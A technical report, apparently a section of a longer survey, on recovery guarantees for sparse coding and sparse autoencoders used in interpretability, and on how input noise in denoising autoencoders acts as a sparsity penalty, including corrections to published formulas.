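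If activations can't be negative, (2, 1, 0) is the only one of these codes left. So non-negativity, which ReLU units enforce, can make codes recoverable that the general conditions don't cover. But it doesn't work for every code. The codes (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) also produce the same input, so we can't tell from that input that all three features were present.

The guarantee from coherence is very conservative. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, a realistic size for a small sparse autoencoder, has a coherence of at least about 0.033, so coherence can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms. If the dictionary's spark is 769, the highest possible value, codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique.

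### What noise changes

With noise, even a perfect solver can't return z exactly. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved that the error need not be much larger than the noise if D is known and z is sparse enough relative to D's coherence.

Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and two codes with at most k active atoms both rebuild x to within ε. Their difference v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and ‖Dv‖ is at most 2ε. Coherence limits how far the atoms in v can cancel each other, which gives ‖Dv‖² ≥ (1 − μ(2k − 1))‖v‖². Therefore

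$$\|v\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \mu(2k-1)}}.$$

For the three atoms in the plane and k = 1, the two codes can differ by at most 2.8ε. As k approaches the limit set by the coherence, the denominator approaches zero, so a little noise can cause a large error. Donoho and colleagues obtained a similar result for L1 methods, but their proof requires codes about twice as sparse. In their simulations, typical errors were far smaller than these bounds.

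A code can be numerically close to the true one and still contain the wrong atoms. The greedy method is certain to choose correctly only if the smallest true activation is large enough relative to the noise. In the three-atom example, suppose atom 1 has activation z₁. Its projection is at least z₁ − ε, while noise could raise the size of another atom's projection to z₁/2 + ε. The greedy method is therefore certain to pick atom 1 if z₁ is more than 4ε. Below that level, it may pick the wrong atom.

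Donoho and colleagues show that an L1 method selects only atoms that belong to the true code if its assumed noise level is set sufficiently above the actual level, although it may miss some of those atoms. Assuming more noise corresponds to a larger λ in the sparse coding loss, so choosing λ involves a trade-off between finding weak features and avoiding false ones.

Noise also increases the amount of data needed to learn D. Suppose N inputs all contain the same single atom. Averaging them estimates the atom's direction with an error proportional to σ/√N, so if σ doubles, the same accuracy takes four times as many inputs. This assumes the learner has already sorted the inputs by atom, which noise also makes harder. More data improves the estimate of D, but each new input has its own noise, which causes error in its code even when D is known exactly.

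### Learning the dictionary as well

The three-atom example also shows that D is easier to learn when fewer atoms are active in each input. When every input has one active atom, the data lie along three rays whose directions are the atoms. But if every input mixes two atoms in varying amounts, the data fill the plane, and any three directions that surround the origin can rebuild every input exactly with at most two non-negative activations. Neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active atoms then distinguishes the true dictionary from the alternatives, so a learner can identify it only from how the data are distributed within the plane.

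In higher dimensions, sparse combinations of atoms leave most of the space empty. An input with two active atoms lies in the plane they span, and planes that share an atom intersect along it. A learner can look for these intersections as long as each atom appears with different atoms across inputs. If two atoms only occur together, the learner can find the plane they span, but no other plane in the data crosses it along either atom.

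This makes learning D harder than finding z. Besides sparse codes and sufficiently distinct atoms, learning D requires enough different combinations of atoms and an algorithm that doesn't get stuck on a wrong dictionary.

### ReLU autoencoders near the true dictionary

An autoencoder doesn't search for the sparsest code, so the guarantees above don't automatically apply to it. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) studied whether an autoencoder could still learn the true dictionary from its reconstruction error alone. Their network had tied weights, so the decoder was the transpose of the encoder. The data were noise-free, with non-negative activations and nearly perpendicular atoms.

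Rangamani and colleagues first assumed that each unit's weights were within a small distance δ of its true atom. A unit whose atom is absent still receives some input, because its weights overlap slightly with the atoms that are present. Each of the k active atoms contributes at most δ + μ times its activation, where μ is the maximum overlap between two different atoms, so the average interference is at most k(δ + μ) times the mean activation. They set the unit's threshold, a negative bias, at twice that amount. They proved that the active units then match the active atoms with a probability that approaches 1 as the dictionary grows, provided that the smallest activations aren't too small.

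A single layer of ReLU units can therefore identify which features are present. It doesn't recover their activations exactly, because the threshold is subtracted from those too.

An atom is active on only about k/m of the inputs, so the average gradient for its unit would be small in any case. In their main theorem, Rangamani and colleagues proved that near the true dictionary this gradient shrinks faster than k/m as the dictionary grows, if k grows more slowly than the square root of m. Training that reached this neighbourhood would therefore tend to stay there, even though the loss contains no sparsity penalty. The threshold keeps the representation sparse instead, and setting it requires knowing roughly how sparse the data are.

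This result is much weaker than a proof that autoencoders learn true features. A near-zero gradient doesn't establish a minimum, although simulations suggested there was one nearby. It also doesn't show that training from random weights would reach it. The copying network described earlier, which has zero error and no features, also has a zero gradient. The simulated inputs were also extremely sparse, with only about two atoms in each, even when there were 4,096 atoms in total.

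### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Researchers use SAEs in the hope that a language model's activations are sparse sums of interpretable directions in superposition, meaning there are more features than dimensions and their directions overlap. Recently, researchers have proved theorems about this approach for data that is assumed to have this structure.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest positive results. It assumes independent, non-negative features, each absent with probability S, and a sparse autoencoder with tied weights and no biases, penalty or noise. If no two atoms of the true dictionary have a positive cosine, that dictionary minimises the reconstruction error as S approaches 1. If there are as many units as features, it is the only dictionary that does so, apart from reordering. This is because an active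 feature almost always occurs alone in this limit. Its own unit responds correctly, and every other unit has a zero or negative pre-activation and stays inactive.

The condition on cosines limits the theorem to dictionaries with at most two atoms per dimension, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. In a simulation, Cui and colleagues put 200 features into 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. The simulation therefore doesn't test the theorem directly, but as predicted, each SAE unit responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser.

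In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed a broader family of methods, including SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. They replaced the true loss with a simpler one in which each feature appears alone. The two losses differ by at most m²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input. If inputs contain one active feature on average, this bound equals C and is useless. It becomes informative only when the average is well below one, which means most inputs contain no active features.

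Even this simplified loss has solutions other than the true features. The loss is zero whenever the network can rebuild each atom on its own. The true dictionary nearly achieves this if its atoms overlap little, but dictionaries that contain none of the true features can do so too. The copying network is again an example, since it rebuilds every input. A low reconstruction error is therefore evidence of recovery only if something else, such as a strict limit on the number of active units, excludes these solutions.

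Training can also stop at a bad solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two units. Unit 1 responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as half of one plus half of the other, while unit 2 never activates. As long as the same features activate the same units, adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the error. They prove that similar solutions exist for a wide range of arrangements in which one unit responds to several features. The theorem doesn't establish how often training stops at one.

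They also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 units on it. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some unit's weights was above 0.95.

| SAE type | Features recovered | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU (a unit outputs zero below a threshold, with no shrinkage above it) | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 84.9% | 0.983 |
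| BatchTopK (the same limit, averaged over a batch of inputs) | 84.8% | 0.981 |

For comparison, the best match among 16,000 random directions would be about 0.15. The theory treats all four activation functions alike, so it can't explain this gap. The benchmark also lies outside the range where the simplified loss is accurate, because each input contains about ten active features. Adding a few known features to the training loss slightly improved recovery of the others, to 87.6% for TopK. Someone has to supply those known features, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

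Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a theorem that doesn't need features to occur one at a time. It uses a form of the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|Dv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse v. In other words, no small group of atoms comes close to cancelling out. Checking every group is impossible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for groups formed by combining the active atoms of two inputs that actually occur.

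Suppose two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct every input with an error below some threshold, and use their atoms in sufficiently varied combinations. The theorem then guarantees that their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. With noisy data, an SAE can't reach zero error without also fitting the noise.

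Nelson and colleagues call such an SAE identifiable, by which they mean that separate training runs agree, not that they find the true features. The runs also find the true features if the data come from a dictionary that meets the conditions, because the true codes then count as one of the two solutions. No one knows whether a language model's activations come from such a dictionary.

### Dense, correlated and hierarchical features

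The assumption about varied combinations in Nelson and colleagues requires that, for every atom, some pairs of inputs share that atom and no other. A "labrador" feature can't meet this requirement if a "dog" feature is always active alongside it, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog".

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains what sparse coding does with such features. The analysis makes no assumption about where the data come from. It derives conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy if the loss has an L1 penalty and the activations are non-negative. For features i and j, with an angle θ between their atoms, one consequence is that −cos θ must lie within the range of

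$$\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j} - 1$$

over the inputs where feature i is inactive. Here z̄ⱼ is the average activation of feature j, which is sometimes zero.

If the features are sparse and independent, feature j takes its full range of values while feature i is off. The expression then runs from −1 to above 1, so every angle is acceptable. But "labrador" is never active when "dog" is inactive. The expression is then always −1, which requires cos θ = 1, so the two atoms would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a complete dog feature and a separate labrador feature.

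The L1 penalty increases with total activation. If the dog and labrador atoms are perpendicular and a labrador activates each at 1, the total activation is 2. A single atom pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41. The optimal dictionary therefore gives labradors their own atom and uses the dog atom only for other dogs. SAE researchers call this feature absorption. It can happen even if the network under study has a general dog feature.

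The same saving is available for any features that occur together, if there are spare atoms. Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution in which each input activates at most one atom, which points in that input's direction. Extra atoms can thus cause sparse coding to learn combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves. A larger penalty delays this but doesn't prevent it in general, because a new atom can lower the loss whenever the error on some input is longer than λ. This happens when two perpendicular atoms are both active, since soft thresholding reduces each activation by λ and leaves an error of length 1.41λ.

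Even strongly correlated features can be stable if each sometimes takes extreme values while the other is inactive. Dense features cause a different distortion. For a single feature and a very small penalty, Dorrell proves that one unit is enough if the feature is active on less than half of the inputs. If it is active on more than half, the optimal solution uses two units with opposite directions. The SAE's bias moves to the median of the data, and the two units represent deviations on either side of it.

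Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the training text, but some on French text and computer code. The result on the training text suggests that trained SAEs behave much like ideal sparse coders in this respect. A dictionary with absorbed features also passes the test, so the result doesn't suggest that the SAE's features are the true ones.

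### What a one-step encoder misses

Dorrell analyses ideal codes, but a standard SAE has to calculate its code in one step, by taking one weighted sum per unit and then applying a threshold or a TopK selection. The example of three atoms in the plane shows how this can make the code worse than the ideal one. The last column of the table gives the output of ReLU(Dᵀx), the encoder that Cui and colleagues analyse.

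| True code | Sparsest non-negative code for the same input | One-step encoder |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

Cui and colleagues use the example in the bottom row to show features vanishing. Part of that loss comes from the input rather than the encoder, because the true code and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same input. The middle row shows the encoder's failure more clearly. The true code is the only non-negative code for that input with fewer than three active atoms, yet the encoder misses feature 2 because the negative overlap with atom 1 exactly cancels its contribution. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity, but their theorems support this only for the kind of encoder they studied.

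Different weights or biases wouldn't fix the problem for all inputs, because the correct activation of unit 1 follows one linear formula when atom 2 is also present and a different one when atom 3 is. A ReLU unit can follow only one linear formula when its output isn't zero. A second step helps. Subtracting 1.5d₁ from the input in the middle row leaves an error with a projection of 0.75 onto atom 2, so an iterative method would activate atom 2.

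Nelson and colleagues measured the effect at a realistic scale. They generated noise-free inputs from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and both positive and negative activations, and trained SAEs that keep the 40 activations with the largest absolute values. Separate runs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.935 between matched atoms. But of the atoms that either of two runs activated on the same input, only 49% were activated by both. When they used orthogonal matching pursuit to compute the codes from the same learned dictionaries, the overlap was 91%, so much of the disagreement came from the encoder.

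They then trained a version with a five-step encoder and a loss term that discourages overlap between atoms. Agreement rose to 99.7%, and reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. The overlap term had almost no effect by itself on these data, so the improvement came from the extra steps. The coherence condition was also stricter than necessary here. Random atoms of this kind have a coherence of about 0.2, which guarantees success for only about three active atoms, but the greedy method worked well with 40.

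The five-step encoder didn't bring the same benefit on real data. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, it reduced the reconstruction error but made separate runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the runs get stuck in different solutions. These activations also may not be sparse sums from any single dictionary, in which case there would be no true code for a better encoder to find.

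## What does adding noise to the inputs do to the training loss?

Noise hides weak features and makes the dictionary harder to learn, but designers of denoising autoencoders add it to the inputs on purpose. Each time a picture x comes up in training, the network receives x + ε, where every number in ε is a fresh Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. The loss compares the output with the clean x. Averaged over all draws of the noise, this loss equals the ordinary reconstruction error plus some extra terms. If noise can replace a sparsity penalty, it must do so through those terms.

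As before, z is the list of pre-activations. Unit j has atom d_j, incoming weights w_j and bias b_j, so z_j = w_j · x + b_j. The network's output for a clean picture x is f(x), and the clean reconstruction error is r = x − f(x).

### The small-noise approximation

When the noise is small, a Taylor expansion describes how it changes output number i:

$$f_i(x+\varepsilon) \approx f_i(x) + J_i\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top} H_i\,\varepsilon$$

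J_i contains the slopes of that output with respect to each input number, and H_i contains its second derivatives. The slopes of all the outputs form a matrix J, the network's Jacobian.

The next step is to square x_i − f_i(x + ε) and average over the noise. Terms with a single noise value average to zero, because the noise has mean zero. Products of two different noise values also average to zero, and each squared value averages to σ². Summing over the outputs gives, up to terms of order σ²,

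$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \|r\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 - \sigma^2\sum_i r_i\,\mathrm{tr}(H_i).$$

Here ‖J‖²_F is the sum of all the squared slopes, and tr(H_i) is the sum of output i's second derivatives with respect to each input number. The Jacobian term is never negative, and it penalizes networks whose output changes a lot when the input changes a little. The last term can have either sign. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that it could reward very high curvature if the predictions are too high or too low on average.

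Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why this term doesn't matter at the minimum. Without noise, the best possible network outputs the average target for each input. Small noise moves that solution only by an amount of order σ², so the average residual is also of order σ². The last term multiplies it by another σ², which makes it negligible. The argument requires a network flexible enough to reach the best solution. (Bishop prints the term with half the weight it has in Rifai and colleagues. Redoing the expansion supports the larger weight, but the result is the same because the term drops out.)

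For a linear network the second derivatives are zero, and the formula is exact for any amount of noise. Suppose the network multiplies a single number of variance s² by a. The expected loss is (1 − a)²s² + σ²a², which is lowest at

$$a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With σ² = 1, a direction of variance 4 keeps 80% of its size, while one of variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Like a squared penalty, noise shrinks the directions in which the data vary least by the largest factor but sets none to zero, so it doesn't produce sparsity in a linear network. The small-noise argument fails first in directions with little variance, which are common in natural images, because the factor there (0.2 in this example) is far from the noiseless solution of 1.

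Noise also removes one of the bad solutions from earlier sections, the network that copies its input. Given noisy pictures, this network passes on all the noise, so its expected error is 3,072σ².

Experiments suggest that the Jacobian penalty is a good substitute for noise when the activation function has no kink. Rifai and colleagues trained classifiers with tanh units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error was 1.82% with neither method, 1.33% with input noise and 1.31% with a Jacobian penalty. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), Camuto, Willetts and colleagues derived the corresponding penalty for noise added at every layer except the last. They found that networks using ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, had similar test losses throughout training whether they were trained with noise or with the penalty. Their theorem assumes a loss with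 infinitely many derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have.

### The Jacobian penalty in a ReLU autoencoder

The slope of ReLU is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Only active units therefore contribute to the Jacobian of the autoencoder, which is the sum of d_j w_jᵀ over those units. The penalty becomes

$$\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{j,k\ \text{active}} (d_j\cdot d_k)(w_j\cdot w_k).$$

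An earlier version of this formula, equation 7 in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014), was wrong. For input noise in an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights, it gives the penalty as ‖WWᵀ diag(f′) Var(x̃)‖²_F. Bricken and colleagues noticed that the matrix shapes don't match. With 10,000 units and 3,072 inputs, the formula multiplies a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix by a 3,072 × 3,072 one. The noise variance is also inside the squared norm, which makes the penalty proportional to σ⁴ instead of σ². At σ = 0.1, that alone makes it 100 times too small. Poole and colleagues confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

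For shared weights, the corrected penalty is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j,k}\varphi'(z_j)\,\varphi'(z_k)\,(w_j\cdot w_k)^2,$$

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Poole and colleagues had concluded that input noise encourages units to learn perpendicular weights, and this conclusion survives the correction. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, had already published an expansion with the right ingredients: a part for each unit, a part for pairs of units, and a factor of σ² in front.

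After the correction, Bricken and colleagues' derivation squares each unit's contribution separately, which drops the products of different units' contributions. These products matter because all the units receive the same noise. Suppose an active unit contributes σ² to the penalty, and we replace it with two identical units that each have half its atom. Squaring separately gives ¼σ² + ¼σ², or half the original penalty. But the two units make the same errors, so the reconstruction is as noisy as before and the actual penalty is still σ².

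In either version, an inactive unit contributes nothing. Bricken and colleagues conclude in their appendix that it is highly advantageous to push pre-activations into the region where the slope is zero, and that only the need to reconstruct the picture keeps some units active. This is right when the encoder and decoder share weights, since no product in the sum is negative. It can fail when the weights are separate, because one unit's noise can cancel another's, and switching off the first unit would then make the output noisier.

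The introduction to the same paper reports that training with the Jacobian penalty alone produced neither sparsity nor receptive fields like those in biology. It also says that this penalty yields no predictions about how the parameters should change. Yet the penalty looks like the sparsity penalty we were looking for. To explain this conflict, we need to look more closely at what happens near a unit's threshold, where the Taylor expansion is least accurate.

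### The exact loss in three terms

Bricken and colleagues avoid the expansion by following the noise through each unit. Let h̃_j be the activation of unit j on the noisy picture and h_j its activation on the clean one. The disturbance Δ_j = h̃_j − h_j is the change due to noise. The decoder is linear, so the noisy output differs from the clean output by the sum of Δ_j d_j, and the error is

$$x - f(x+\varepsilon) = r - \sum_j \Delta_j d_j.$$

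Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

$$\|r\|^2\;\underbrace{-\,2\sum_j (r\cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j]}_{\text{margin}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_j \|d_j\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j^2]}_{\text{sparsity}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq k}(d_j\cdot d_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_k]}_{\text{specialization}}.$$

The labels are Bricken and colleagues' own. Nothing here is approximate, and the formula holds for any amount of noise.

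The exact version also contains the Jacobian penalty. If every pre-activation is far from zero compared with the noise, inactive units stay inactive and each active unit passes the noise on unchanged, so Δ_j = w_j · ε. The average disturbance is then zero, the margin term vanishes, and the sparsity and specialization terms add up to exactly σ²‖J‖²_F. The exact version therefore adds the behaviour of units close enough to the threshold for noise to switch them on or off.

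### One unit near its threshold

The noise reaching unit j has standard deviation σ‖w_j‖. Suppose this equals 1. The calculations in this example, and the checks of the published formulas against them, are this report's, not Bricken and colleagues'.

If the pre-activation is +1, the noise falls below −1 about 16% of the time and switches the unit off. The activation then drops from 1 to 0, so the squared disturbance is 1. The rest of the time, the disturbance equals the noise. The two cases contribute 0.159 and 0.599 to the mean squared disturbance, for a total of about 0.76.

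If the pre-activation is −1, the noise has to exceed 1 to produce a nonzero activation. That also occurs 16% of the time, but the activation is only the excess, so noise of 1.3 produces an activation of 0.3. The mean squared disturbance is 0.075, about a tenth of the value at +1.

| Pre-activation | Average disturbance | Mean squared disturbance | Published formula | Small-noise approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
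| −3 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.131 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.401 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.083 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.008 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 1 |
| +3 | 0.0004 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1 |

The published formula for active units is correct here, but the one for inactive units, equation 25, is not. It integrates ε² over all noise above |z|, as if the whole noise value reached the output once the unit switched on. The disturbance is only ε − |z|, so the correct expression is

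$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] = \int_{|z|}^{\infty} (\varepsilon-|z|)^2\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \qquad (z\le 0),$$

where p is the density of the noise after the weights. Equation 25 overstates the cost of an inactive unit about fivefold at −1 and more than twentyfold at −2. Bricken and colleagues use it to argue that an active unit costs more than an inactive one, and the correction makes that argument stronger.

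Bricken and colleagues also make a smaller mistake when they calculate the probability that noise will flip a unit. They divide the pre-activation by the variance of the noise instead of its standard deviation. Both are 1 in this example, so the table doesn't show the difference. Their formula for the average disturbance is correct. The main text describes the pattern in words, and the faulty integral appears only in the appendix. Bricken (2025) reprints the main text with the same claims in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*.

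The mean squared disturbance always increases with a unit's pre-activation, and it equals 0.5 at the threshold. Lowering the pre-activation therefore always reduces the sparsity term, but only by a tiny amount when the pre-activation is −3 or +3.

### The margin term can be a reward

Noise raises a ReLU unit's average activation because the threshold cuts off low values and leaves high ones. The increase is largest at the threshold, where it averages 0.40, and shrinks equally on both sides. Bricken and colleagues infer that the loss is lower when pre-activations are far from zero in either direction, so a unit should jump from clearly off to clearly on.

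But the margin term multiplies this average disturbance by −2(r · d_j), which can be positive or negative. If the clean reconstruction already contains too much of atom j, r · d_j is negative and the extra activation increases the error, whereas if it contains too little, the extra activation reduces it. For an atom of length 1, a pre-activation of −1 and a shortfall of r · d_j = 0.5, the margin term is −0.083 and the sparsity term is 0.075, so noise in this unit slightly reduces the expected loss. With an excess of the same size, the two terms add up to 0.159.

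Shortfalls are likely to be common. Soft thresholding leaves one along every active atom, and the decoder's bias creates another. When the bias is at its best value, the average output for noisy inputs equals the average picture, so outputs for clean inputs fall short on average by exactly the amount that noise adds to the average output.

Grouping the same terms differently avoids the problem with the sign:

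$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 = \|x-\mathbb{E}f(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}f(x+\varepsilon)\|^2$$

The first part is the reconstruction error of the average noisy output, and the second is the variance of that output. Only the variance is always a penalty. A single unit's variance is 0.75 at +1 and 0.07 at −1, so the case for keeping units inactive doesn't depend on the margin term. The case for a jump over the threshold is weaker. An active unit's variance increases slightly as it moves further above zero, and Bricken and colleagues note that the margin and sparsity terms pull active units in opposite directions.

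### What the specialization term rewards

Two units respond to the same noise to the extent that their weights overlap. The average product of their disturbances is σ²(w_j · w_k) if both units are well above their thresholds, and close to zero if either is well below.

Suppose σ = 1, the encoder and decoder share weights of length 1, and two active units have an overlap of 0.8. The sparsity term adds 1 for each unit, and the specialization term adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, for a total of 3.28. If the two units were perpendicular, the total would be 2. The loss can therefore fall if similar units are rarely active together or if their weights become less similar.

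Bricken and colleagues argue that units should specialize in different, localized features of the data, but the specialization term alone doesn't require the features to be localized. The waves that PCA learns each cover the whole patch, but because they are perpendicular, they would bring the term to zero just as well as edge detectors in separate places. With separate encoder and decoder weights, the term can even be negative if two units have overlapping incoming weights and opposing atoms.

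To test the theory, they applied 100 noise patterns to each of several CIFAR-10 pictures and measured the average product of the disturbances. This product was lower in networks trained with more noise. That fits the theory but doesn't show that the weights had specialized, because the product also falls when fewer units are active. Their attempts to measure specialization directly failed. By measures such as the similarity between pairs of units, the random-looking weights of a network trained without noise scored as more specialized than weights that were visibly edge detectors.

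Local features need a different argument, based on the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose an edge raises 16 pixels by 0.5 each and σ = 0.5. A unit with equal weights on those pixels and a weight vector of length 1 receives a signal of 2.0 and noise of 0.5, a ratio of 4. If the unit spreads its weights evenly over 32 pixels, half of which the edge doesn't touch, the signal falls to 1.41 while the noise stays at 0.5, so the ratio falls to 2.8. Weights on pixels the edge doesn't touch pick up noise but no signal. This favours localized weights only if the features in the data are localized, since the best weights for a pattern that covers the whole picture would also cover the whole picture.

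### Larger weights don't help

With an L1 penalty alone, a model can lower its loss just by rescaling its atoms. Input noise leaves no such loophole.

Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of +1 and noise of standard deviation 1. Multiplying its weights and bias by 10 raises both the pre-activation and the noise's standard deviation to 10, so the noise switches the unit off just as often. The mean squared disturbance rises by a factor of 100, but if the atom becomes ten times shorter to keep the reconstruction the same, ‖d_j‖² falls by a factor of 100 and the sparsity term doesn't change. Neither do the margin and specialization terms. A better ratio of signal to noise does help, and it depends on the direction of the weights and on how negative the bias is relative to their length.

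The protection depends on where the noise enters. When Bricken and colleagues added noise before a deeper layer instead, the earlier layers learned weights and biases so large that the noise had little effect.

### The bias as a penalty weight

With orthonormal atoms and non-negative activations, a shared bias of −λ has the same effect as an L1 penalty of weight λ. Bricken and colleagues found that the biases in their noise-trained networks converged to nearly the same negative value, and that the incoming weight vectors converged to nearly the same length. Replacing the 10,000 biases with a single shared one left performance and sparsity almost unchanged.

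If the weights have length c instead of 1, what matters is the bias divided by c. For example, let p be the projection of the picture onto the direction of the weights, with c = 0.5 and a bias of −1. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,p-1)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p-2),$$

and the decoder can undo the factor of 0.5. The unit behaves as if λ were 2. Comparing biases between networks without taking account of weight length can therefore be misleading.

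This gives the threshold a way to rise with the noise, which the sparse coding model lacked. Training a denoising autoencoder can raise the threshold automatically, because a low threshold lets noise through. The equivalence with an L1 penalty is only approximate, since the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't be orthonormal. The threshold may also scale differently with the noise. In the Laplace model λ is proportional to σ², but a unit that only had to keep false activations at a fixed rate would need a threshold proportional to σ.

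Bricken and colleagues "loosely" relate the sparsity term to an L1 penalty because both are sums of non-negative amounts, one for each unit. They are right to be cautious, because an L1 penalty adds up activations, while the sparsity term adds up squared disturbances. Raising a unit's pre-activation from +3 to +30 multiplies its L1 penalty by ten but hardly changes its contribution to the sparsity term, which levels off at 1. The L1 penalty is zero for all inactive units, but the contribution to the sparsity term is about 13 times as high at a pre-activation of −1 as at −2, so noise also penalizes units that are nearly active.

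A fixed penalty for each active unit matches the effect of the noise more closely than an L1 penalty does. If the atoms and weights are orthonormal, leaving out a feature with activation a adds a² to the reconstruction error, and including it adds about σ² from noise, so including it reduces the total error roughly when a is greater than σ. In the sparse coding loss, where the error is halved, this corresponds to a penalty of σ²/2 per active unit. This also partly explains why a squared penalty can produce sparsity, which Bricken and colleagues find puzzling. The penalty squares the slopes of the units rather than their activations, and squaring doesn't change a slope that is either 0 or 1.

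### Why the Jacobian penalty fails by itself

Training with the Jacobian penalty doesn't make networks sparse, even though the penalty is nearly a count of active units, probably because gradient descent can't use the penalty to lower a unit's bias. For a single unit, the small-noise column of the table is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Lowering the bias slightly doesn't change the penalty on any picture unless the unit is exactly at the threshold, so the computed gradient with respect to the bias is zero.

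Arpit and colleagues predicted this effect and tested it. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST and on small patches of CIFAR-10 images, fixing the length of each unit's weight vector at 1. One of their models was a contractive autoencoder, which penalizes the Jacobian of the hidden layer instead of the Jacobian of the output. With ReLU units and weight vectors of length 1, that penalty is exactly a constant times the number of active units, but increasing the constant left the share of active units unchanged. A stronger penalty did reduce activity with sigmoid units, whose slope varies smoothly, and adding noise to the inputs reduced activity with ReLU units.

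*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* supports the same explanation with work on much larger networks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that ReLU's slopes stay constant when the parameters change slightly, which creates false minima for any attempt to reduce the slopes. They designed an activation function with gradually increasing slopes to avoid this.

With real noise, some noisy copies of a picture fall on each side of the threshold, so averaging over them turns the step into a ramp. For a unit with an atom of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the slope of the sparsity term with respect to the bias is 0.17 at a pre-activation of −1, 0.32 at +1, and 0.008 at +3. Training therefore lowers the biases of units near their thresholds and has almost no direct effect on units far above them.

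On this account, both of Bricken and colleagues' statements about the Jacobian penalty can be true, because the appendix is about where the penalty is low and the introduction is about where training ends up. The appendix also tests its prediction that pre-activations will move to regions of zero slope, but it uses real noise, so the test doesn't show that the penalty alone could move them there.

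Arpit and colleagues give a different explanation for why real noise works. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion averages to zero over all possible noise, but not over the finite number of samples in a training run. When they trained with only that term, activity still fell as the noise increased. Random fluctuations in this term may therefore contribute to sparsity, in addition to the effect of the averaged loss.

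Large batches should separate the two explanations, because they average out the fluctuations without changing the averaged loss. Bricken and colleagues' results are mixed. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, a network became sparse even when each update used all 50,000 pictures and the learning rate was low, which favours the averaged loss as the explanation. When the inputs were instead 256-number summaries of the pictures, produced by another network, plain gradient descent with large batches or low learning rates left about half the units active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise had averaged out of the gradient. But the three terms are averages over the noise, so a larger batch can't remove them. Perhaps the averaged loss on these simpler data has a second minimum, with more units active, that only noisier training escapes.

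## Do networks trained on noisy inputs become sparse in practice?

Researchers trained networks to clean up corrupted inputs long before anyone measured how many units were active. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a random share of each picture's pixels to zero and trained an autoencoder to restore the missing values, in order to get good starting weights for deep classifiers. On handwritten digits, denoising autoencoders learn filters that are shaped like short pen strokes and look somewhat like Gabor filters.

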